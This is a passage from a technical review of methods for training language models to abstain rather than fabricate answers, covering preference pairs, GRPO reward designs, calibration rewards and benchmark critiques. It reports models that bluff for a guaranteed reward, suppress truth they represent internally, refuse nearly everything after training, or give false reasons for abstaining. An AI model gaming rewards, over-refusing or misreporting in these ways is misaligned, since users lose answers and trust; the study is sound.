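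Moya's team suggests adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature, with the winner picked at random. For abstention, a tie could pair a short admission of ignorance with a long one. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses ties by their estimated effect on the model's reliance on the unwanted feature, so developers need fewer of them. Developers who discard ties, as in the legal dataset, may be losing useful training data.

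### Why fixed pairs go stale

DPO compares only the two responses in each pair. After training on "I don't know" over "3 July", a model may switch to "15 June", another of DeepSeek-V3's guesses, which no pair penalises. Including several different fabrications for each question and sampling again from the partly trained model should both help.

Old pairs also lose their influence unevenly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, once training has raised a pair's log-odds by 30, the pair has less than a tenth of its initial influence. More of the remaining influence then comes from pairs the model hasn't learned to satisfy. Some of these are hard but correct, while others may be mislabelled, such as a pair that prefers "I don't know" on a question the model can answer correctly.

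*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier methods of selecting pairs for judging quality from the data alone, without considering the model being trained. A pair that was useful at the start of training may be redundant or wrong for the model halfway through.

Generating new responses during training doesn't guarantee a better result. Cheng's team also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that does this. Right answers and justified abstentions together made up 76.5% of its responses, slightly below the 77.9% for DPO with fixed pairs. The reward model that scored the new responses was itself trained on fixed pairs, so PPO only partly avoided the problem.

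Stopping early has more direct support. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, both ordinary and style-debiased DPO finished about 6 points below their best accuracy on QuALITY. Halving the rate reduced the drop to just over 1 point. Stale pairs may have contributed, but the experiment didn't separate their effect from the other effects of training for too long.

### Choosing the mix and the wording

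None of these teams varied the mix of known and unknown questions while holding everything else constant. Equal numbers of pairs for and against abstention are a sensible starting point, but this is based on the calculation with $u$, not an experiment. A developer who wants a higher threshold for answering can give more weight to fabrications on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Adding more questions that it always gets wrong would make it more cautious overall without teaching it when to switch from answering to abstaining.

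The known and unknown questions should also cover the same topics. If every unknown question is about a birthday and every known one is about a capital city, the model can learn to abstain on birthdays. OpenAI faced a similar problem with harmful requests and had its models rewrite them into harmless requests that were as similar as possible. A developer could extend this method to factual questions by pairing a question about Kalai's birthday with one about a birthday the model knows, though this extension is untested.

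Researchers have also chosen different wordings for abstention. Cheng's team used a single sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". Xu and colleagues picked one of 50 sentences at random when the model hadn't produced a refusal itself, and Liang's team asked the model to write the expressions of uncertainty. Using a single sentence makes abstentions easy to count, but a model that learns only one may sound mechanical. No direct comparison shows which approach best teaches a model to abstain at the right times.

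The nearest evidence concerns refusals of unsafe requests. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with ones the model generated, and adopts the latter. This fits FLAME's finding that chosen responses work better when they come from the model, though that experiment was about facts rather than phrasing.

Whatever wording the abstentions use, the same set should appear among both the chosen and the rejected responses. If the chosen abstentions are polite and the rejected ones curt, the model may learn to be polite instead of learning when to abstain. Developers who want more helpful abstentions can train for that separately by ranking abstentions that ask for the missing information above a bare "I don't know".

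## Training with explicit scores instead of comparisons

Because a preference pair can't show how much worse a made-up date like "3 July" is than "I don't know", many research groups have scored each answer directly since 2025. If an error should lose 3 points, the developer sets its reward to −3. The model also writes new answers throughout training, so training doesn't rely on fixed pairs that become outdated.

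Explicit scoring comes from the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful training of this kind uses a binary reward, which gives credit for a correct final answer and none for anything else. Since this encourages guessing, the obvious remedy is to give abstention its own score.

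### Three scores

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues give a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. They train with GRPO, which turns each response's reward $r_i$ into an advantage relative to its group of samples:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here sd is the standard deviation. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

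Suppose a model responds to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday eight times, inventing a date six times and abstaining twice. Under a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, all eight responses score −1. Every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fabrication gets −0.58.

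| Group of eight | Correct answer | Abstention | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 right, 3 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean score is negative. If a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores −1, this happens when errors outnumber correct answers. If an error scores $-L$ instead, it happens when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below $L/(1+L)$, the threshold for answering. Each group therefore gives a noisy estimate, from a few attempts, of whether the model knows the answer.

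Wei and colleagues say that training penalises abstention in any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer, which they call "anti-abstention". The second row of the table is a counterexample. Not penalising abstention there is desirable, since a model that is right once in six attempts should abstain under a 50% threshold. Wei and colleagues found that abstention became rarer in these groups during training, which would happen if correct answers outnumbered errors in most of them.

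This table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model also received retrieved documents. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction in the prompt) | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 7.6% | 39.7% |
| RLKF (Xu's version) | 49.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |
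| GRPO with a binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The model trained with TruthRL fabricated answers less than half as often as the untrained model and gave more correct answers. Training with the binary reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated abstention. Per 100 questions, TruthRL produced 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer fabrications than the binary reward.

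Without retrieval, training can't improve results by making the model better at reading documents, so this setting more directly tests whether the model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. Averaged over four question sets, TruthRL cut Llama's fabrications from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%, a much smaller loss than with R-Tuning. TruthRL also avoided R-Tuning's collapse on school mathematics, abstaining on only 2.7% of the problems.

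Wei's team then varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and $a$ for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being correct is above $(1+a)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Abstained | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
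| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They conclude that 0 is the best score for "I don't know", but their measure is correct answers minus fabrications, which is the same as the reward they prefer. If the measure subtracts more than about 1.7 points for each error, the model trained with a score of +0.5 does better.

### Collapse into abstention

The same three scores can make a model far too cautious. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with these scores on Natural Questions, and abstention rose rapidly while accuracy fell. The final model abstained on 53.6% of the test questions, and Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83.0%.

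They attribute this "abstention trap" to groups like the one about Kalai's birthday, which contain only errors and abstentions. Early in training, these made up most of the groups that could change how often the model abstained. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't reduce their effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With an abstention reward of −0.5 instead of 0, the advantage in the birthday example is still +1.73. Once the model abstains in every sample, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

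KARL sets the scores according to whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is correct, correct answers score +1, and errors and abstentions both score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score +1 and errors −1. KARL therefore updates its estimate of what the model knows at every step, whereas the labels that Wei's team added to TruthRL's reward stayed fixed.

Training has two stages. In the first, part of the data uses a binary reward that gives both errors and abstentions a score of 0, so groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect. This lets accuracy rise before the model learns to abstain widely. In the second stage, all the data uses KARL's own scores.

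| Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions | Right | Abstained | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three fixed scores | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gave 8 more correct answers per 100 questions than the fixed scores, but also 5 more fabrications. It is the better choice only if the penalty for a fabrication is less than about 1.5 points. On the other three question sets, the break-even penalty was between 2.8 and 9. The difference is partly due to KARL's threshold, which treats a question as known after a single correct answer. With eight attempts, a question that the model gets right 10% of the time counts as known 57% of the time.

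The opposite failure occurs when a model almost never abstains before training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B on competition mathematics. The model had abstained on only 0.03% of the problems beforehand, so there was almost never an abstention to reward during training, and it never abstained afterwards.

They then fine-tuned the model on data in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know", before applying reinforcement learning. It now abstained on 39% of problems. Errors fell to 26%, from 34% with reinforcement learning alone, but correct answers fell from 66% to 35%. Random labels taught the model to say the words, at the cost of nearly half of its correct answers. (The two runs also used different abstention rewards, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole loss.)

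### Which way a model tips

On multiple-choice medical questions, the same team varied the abstention reward for two models. Without the option to abstain, Granite was right 46.8% of the time and Qwen3 4B 67.5%.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen3 abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

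Granite switched from answering to abstaining as the threshold passed its average accuracy. The test had only about 100 questions, but this pattern fits a theory in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026).

They study rewards that offer a choice between a certain payment $b$ and an attempt that pays $r$ if it succeeds. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, the simplest version of their condition is that attempts survive training when

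$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For abstention, adding $L$ to every score makes "I don't know" always worth $L$ and a correct answer worth $1+L$. The condition then becomes $p > L/(1+L)$, which is the usual threshold, except that $p$ is the model's average accuracy before training rather than its chance of being right on one question.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on school arithmetic problems. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, which puts the critical penalty at 2.34.

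| Penalty for an error | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (two runs) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | About 6% |
| 9.4 (two runs) | 90% | At least 99% in both |

Ideally, the model would answer the easy problems and abstain on the hard ones, but it mostly learned a general level of willingness to answer. At the lower penalties, it answered most problems on which its chance of being right was below the threshold. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training.

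The model trained with a penalty of 2.9 should have stopped answering, because it started below the required accuracy. But its accuracy on the questions it answered rose past 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between attempts getting better and attempts dying out. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering.

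An experiment on logic problems tested this explanation by rewarding attempts at random. The average reward at the start was the same as with the real checker, but improving did not raise it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five models trained with the real checker kept attempting answers and two runs were undecided. All nine models trained with random rewards collapsed.

Mohamadi and colleagues may have seen the same race in their training method, Reinforced Hesitation, which gives each error a score of $-L$. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With $L$ at 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With $L$ at 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

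*Honesty Is a Race* also suggests rewarding attempts generously at first, then reducing the reward once the model's success rate is high enough for the harsher scoring. This worked on the logic problems. For abstention, it would mean starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves, but the paper did not test this.

A KL penalty may not prevent a model from collapsing into almost never answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that it allows this collapse more readily than a penalty on changes to the model's weights does. When a model almost never answers, the reward and the KL penalty both push it only weakly back towards answering.

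### Collapse into bluffing

A guaranteed reward can also go to a false claim. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to judge whether a program has a bug. A model that answered "buggy" earned a reward only if it gave an input on which the program failed. A model that answered "correct" always earned 0.3, because tests can reveal a bug but can't prove that there isn't one. A model could therefore call a buggy program correct and still earn 0.3.

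The condition needs another term here, because "correct" is sometimes the right answer:

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Training on sound programs also makes the model more likely to call buggy ones "correct", and $\kappa$ measures this effect. The effect shrinks as the model's verdicts on the sound programs become consistent. These results are for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, with $p$ measured before reinforcement learning.

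| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy | Sound programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

Rewarding the model too little for finding bugs made it bluff, and rewarding it too much made it report bugs that weren't there. These results come from single runs with a small model, but a similar incentive to bluff exists whenever a reward gives credit for claims nobody can check, such as an invented birthday that no web page contradicts. In the logic experiments, a probe could still tell true from false in the collapsed models' internal activity, so the models still represented the distinction but had stopped reporting it.

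### One model for each penalty, or one for all

Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but correct answers also fell, from 88.6% to about 63%. With a penalty of 1, the model gave 6.25% wrong answers and 87.6% correct ones. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 outscores the one trained with a penalty of 1 only when a wrong answer loses more than about 7 points.

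The copies can also be used in sequence. The system starts with the most cautious copy and, each time one abstains, passes the question to the next most cautious, ending with the copy trained with no penalty. This answered 90.0% of problems correctly, close to the 91.1% from a vote among 16 answers, with an average of only 1.58 attempts per problem. But wrong answers rose to 10.0%, so the system recovered correct answers by giving up most of the caution.

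Training one model with the penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient than training a separate copy for each penalty. When Mohamadi's team trained a single model this way, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 across the separate copies. They suspected that the model treated the changing penalty partly as noise.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, blame two features of earlier training methods. One is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the birthday example, a penalty of 9 makes the rewards −9 and 0 instead of −1 and 0. This raises the abstentions' advantage from 0.75 to 6.75 before division, but after division it is 1.73 in both cases. The size of the penalty affects the divided advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and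 abstentions, and these were rare.

Dropping the division exposes the other problem. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore scale the rewards for a target $t$:

$$r = \begin{cases} (1-t)^b & \text{correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{abstention} \\ -t\,(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{error} \end{cases}$$

Every value of $b$ gives the same threshold, $t$. For a 90% target, $b=0$ gives +1 for a correct answer and −9 for an error, while $b=1$ gives +0.1 and −0.9. During training, $b$ increases from 0 to 1, so the model gets a strong signal early and stable updates later.

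As the stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

Terven and colleagues provide some evidence that removing the division by the standard deviation isn't enough. They trained without it, using He's rewards with $b$ fixed at 1. The share of trivia questions that Qwen3 14B answered fell by only 2 percentage points when the requested threshold rose from 65% to 85%. This fits He's finding that fixing $b$ at 1 weakens the signal, although Terven's team also trained on just 504 questions, compared with He's 30,000.

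Terven's team had more success leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which answers to show. The selector showed answers to 30.9% of the trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence showed answers to only 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On Natural Questions, however, the selector still scored below a system that always abstains.

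### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can also have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

$$r = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of error that forecasters use. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

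| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A model scores higher on average by stating its true chance of being right, $p$, than by misstating it. Its average score is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honest probabilities, can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher score than an honest attempt. With the 60% answer, an honest model would average −0.07, but it would score 0 if it gave an answer it knew was wrong and stated 0% confidence.

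*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) can safely use a logarithmic score because the model states its confidence in an answer it has already given, so it can't raise its reward by choosing a worse answer. The logarithmic score also penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. A model that states 99% confidence in a wrong answer loses 4.6 points under the logarithmic score and 0.98 under the Brier score.

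Damani's team trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that came with ten or fewer paragraphs of text, after they had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer. Calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR, compared with 0.37 with a binary reward, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the binary reward). On six other question sets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, which was lower than the binary reward's 0.46 but still large.

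The model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it were right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence, its calibration error would be zero. Damani's team found that the model stated higher confidence for a random right answer than for a random wrong one only about 69% of the time.

When a model states its confidence, a developer can choose or change the threshold for showing answers after training, for example by hiding any answer below 75%. But the reward does not train the model to say "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues found that their models outscored an RLCR-style model on competition mathematics whenever errors carried a penalty.

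### Someone still has to check the answer

All these methods need a way to check whether an answer is right during training. They therefore still require labelling, but the task is to grade each response instead of choosing between responses. KARL needs a reference answer to determine whether a group contains a correct answer, and RLCR needs one to calculate $c$.

Grading errors also shift the threshold. If a grader rejects a fifth of correct answers, a model that is right 60% of the time appears to be right only 48% of the time. TruthRL's scores would then train it to abstain when it should answer. If a grader accepts a fifth of wrong answers, a model that is right 40% of the time appears to be right 52% of the time and learns to guess.

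Such mistakes are easy to make even with short answers. Terven's team graded by exact matching, then reviewed 150 responses. Of the 104 they judged correct, exact matching had marked 40 as wrong. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so 40 out of 104 isn't the overall error rate, but the training rewards came from the same kind of matching.

Questions without a reference answer are even harder to score. A developer can't score an answer about a birthday that nobody has recorded, except by assuming that every specific date is a guess. Developers usually hope that a model trained on recorded facts will also abstain when asked about unrecorded ones. TruthRL's gains carried over to question sets it wasn't trained on, but those questions also had reference answers.

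## Checking that the model abstains for the right reason

A model that says "I don't know" more often after training may have learned which facts it lacks, or it may only have learned to say the phrase. Either change can reduce the number of wrong answers, so a developer needs several measures to tell them apart.

### What to count

Suppose a model answers $C$ of a test's $N$ questions correctly, gets $W$ wrong, and abstains on the rest. The table compares two invented models on 100 questions. Before training, each model could reliably answer 65 of them. The bold model gets 60 right and 20 wrong, while the cautious one gets 45 right and 10 wrong.

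| Measure | Formula | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | $C/N$ | 60% | 45% |
| Share attempted | $(C+W)/N$ | 80% | 55% |
| Accuracy when attempting | $C/(C+W)$ | 75% | 82% |
| Over-abstention | Abstentions on known questions, divided by known questions | 3% (2 of 65) | 28% (18 of 65) |
| Penalised score, $L=0$ | $C-LW$ | 60 | 45 |
| Penalised score, $L=1$ | $C-LW$ | 40 | 35 |
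| Penalised score, $L=3$ | $C-LW$ | 0 | 15 |
| Penalised score, $L=9$ | $C-LW$ | −120 | −45 |

The bold model scores higher than the cautious one only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 points. This break-even penalty is the difference in right answers (15) divided by the difference in wrong ones (10). At a penalty of 9, a model that abstained on everything would score 0, which is higher than either model's score.

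Most of these measures are easy to improve by making the model worse. Guessing raises plain accuracy, answering only the easiest questions raises accuracy on attempted questions, and never abstaining reduces over-abstention to zero. The penalised score is harder to game, but it doesn't show whether a low score comes from ignorance or from poor judgement about when to answer.

A more direct test is to make the model guess on the questions where it abstained. If it abstained at random, its guesses should be right about as often as its answers to the questions it answered. If it abstained mostly where it lacked the answer, its guesses should be right much less often.

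### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA to two OpenAI models, the bold o4-mini and the newer, more cautious GPT-5-mini. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each error loses more than about 0.08 points.

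Kalai and colleagues then ran what amounts to the guessing test described above, telling both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. The result suggests that its earlier abstentions were mostly well placed. It had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but only roughly 9% of its extra attempts were right, since they covered about 62% of the questions and added 5.8 percentage points of right answers.

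The paper's main experiment tested whether a developer who looks at benchmark scores would adopt a technique that reduces fabrication. The technique was a consistency check. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The wrong-answer figures here are calculated from the reported scores.

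| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after | Right minus wrong when the prompt states a penalty of 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% | 46 and 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% | 18 and 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% | 22 and 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% | 14 and 17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but plain accuracy fell for all four models, so a team choosing between versions by accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without it.

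The consistency check raises all four scores even when the prompt doesn't mention that errors lose a point. GPT-5's score rises from 5 to 28. Stating the penalty matters more when it is zero. In that setting, the researchers told the models always to guess and changed the check to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy then rose by one or two points for each model. A developer could therefore use consistency checking without lowering the headline accuracy score, although this version of the check doesn't reduce fabrication by abstaining.

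Few well-known benchmarks give developers a reason to check this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use or developers often cite, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a grading scale that may place an abstention below a fabrication. HELM, one of the leaderboards, has a wider collection that includes questions whose right answer is "unknown", but these aren't in its main ranking.

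Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this can't replace counting fabrications, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

Company announcements can have the same gap. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a large gain in knowledge, but these percentages don't show how often either model abstained. On the original SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on only about 1% of questions, according to the table.

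Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes that benchmarks count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, publish abstention rates and add measures of calibration. He also proposes keeping safety refusals out of these counts.

### Five methods, reproduced

Published gains in factuality are hard to compare because each team uses its own model, questions and measure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports the first independent reproduction of five methods: FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO, FAITH and FLAME, which ranks whole answers by precision.

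None reproduced in full. FLAME's biographies were again more accurate than those from ordinary DPO, but by 2.6 points rather than the published 5.6, and the claim that FLAME was no less helpful did not hold up. An AI judge preferred its responses to those of the ordinary model only 37.7% of the time, against a published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model did better than the model it was trained from, but a version that the researchers trained themselves did worse than the model they started with.

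They also trained all five on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on the same questions. These are the results for 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The wrong answers and the last column are calculated from the other columns.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when attempting | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | −12.0 |
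| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 21.5% | −8.5 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 17.1% | −12.3 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 18.0% | −11.4 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 8.9% | −48.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 4.9% | −90.2 |

The two methods with the highest plain accuracy made by far the most errors. FactGRPO also had the highest score on a common SimpleQA summary metric, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when attempting, even though it fabricated more than three times as often as the original model. FAITH is meant to teach a model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer. In the researchers' runs on FAITH's own test sets, it classified 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown and then answered nearly all of them.

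No method significantly beat the original model on accuracy here or on TruthfulQA, where FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points. Two gains on long-answer tasks were significant, but one was tiny and the other came from FAITH replying with only a word or two, which left little to get wrong.

KnowRL shows how a model's accuracy score can rise while it answers fewer questions correctly. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. The paper reported that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%, when they tested the released model on 500 questions. But that accuracy excluded refusals, which had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%, while the number of correct answers had fallen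 from nine to two.

| KnowRL's released model on 500 questions | Right | Wrong | Refused | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 440 | 51 | 2.00% |
| After training | 2 | 33 | 465 | 5.71% |

The new model still scores much better when wrong answers are penalised, because it lost 7 right answers and avoided about 407 wrong ones. That doesn't show that it refuses for the right reason. If it had kept a random 35 of its original 449 attempts, we would expect it to keep 0.7 of the nine right answers. It kept two, which could easily be luck. The result is consistent with a model that has learned to refuse nearly everything on a test where nearly everything is too hard for it.

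The comparison on a common model has serious limits. To save compute, the researchers trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to a frozen model, instead of the whole network. They ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and FAITH for about a fifth of one pass through its data. They ran each method only once, left out FAITH's final stage, and replaced FLAME's unreleased reward models with their own. Full-scale training could well have produced better results. These limits don't affect the KnowRL result in the table, since that model came from KnowRL's developers.

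The graders were unreliable too. Switching to a second AI judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and changed how those methods ranked. These changes were larger than most differences between methods, so a gain of two or three points from one judge and one source is weak evidence that a method is better.

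### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA measures whether a model abstains when it doesn't remember something. A model should also abstain when no one could answer the question. For example, a user might say that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

That example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have a false premise, concern events after the model's training or leave out necessary information. The researchers made unanswerable versions of three mathematics and science tests by deleting the facts before the final question. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. They count any reply that withholds a definite answer as an abstention,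 including one that asks for the dog's weight.

Model size made almost no difference to abstention in the models tested. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Training for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, each with the ordinary model it was made from. Both reasoning models got worse at abstaining even on mathematics, where they answered more of the answerable questions correctly. They often invented the information a problem lacked and then used it to solve the problem.

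Letting one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate, but it abstained as often as before or less often. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. That fits the evidence that models represent uncertainty internally and then answer anyway.

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured recall across the training stages of Tülu 3, an open family of models. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised recall on most kinds of question, but recall fell on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced recall.

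A model that invents birthdays could still do well on AbstentionBench, because it can spot that a question leaves out a dog's weight by reading carefully. To abstain when it doesn't know a birthday, it needs some ability to tell what it has memorized. The models tested are also old, with the newest dating from early 2025. An 8-billion-parameter judge model decided which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

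Giving a model access to search can have a similar effect to reasoning. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, one small model, Hermes 3 3B, abstained on 60.8% of questions without search and 27.5% with it. The abstention rates of the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average.

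The researchers' questions are more useful than the average they report, because they matched each kind of unanswerable question with answerable ones of similar length and meaning. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is paired with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" A model can't do well on both by reacting only to the topic.

### Abstaining because the option is there

The wording of a prompt can also produce abstentions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

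Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked the same models the problems they had abstained on. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that they could have answered all along, but guessing alone would get 50%. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 66% implies that it knew about a third of them. By the study's averages, the models were right about 91% of the time on the problems they chose to answer, so they did tend to abstain on harder problems. With a penalty above about 2 points per error, abstaining on these problems would even score better on average than answering them.

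The models still abstained on some problems they could solve. In about 40% of these cases, a separate program judged that the written reasoning had reached the right conclusion, yet the final answer was "Unknown". When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, the models' answer at least 94.6% of the time was that the problem was objectively unanswerable, which was never true. A model's explanation of why it abstained is therefore poor evidence of the real cause.

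Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, so the meaning of the word hardly mattered. In one response, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so it had apparently inferred the purpose of the third option.

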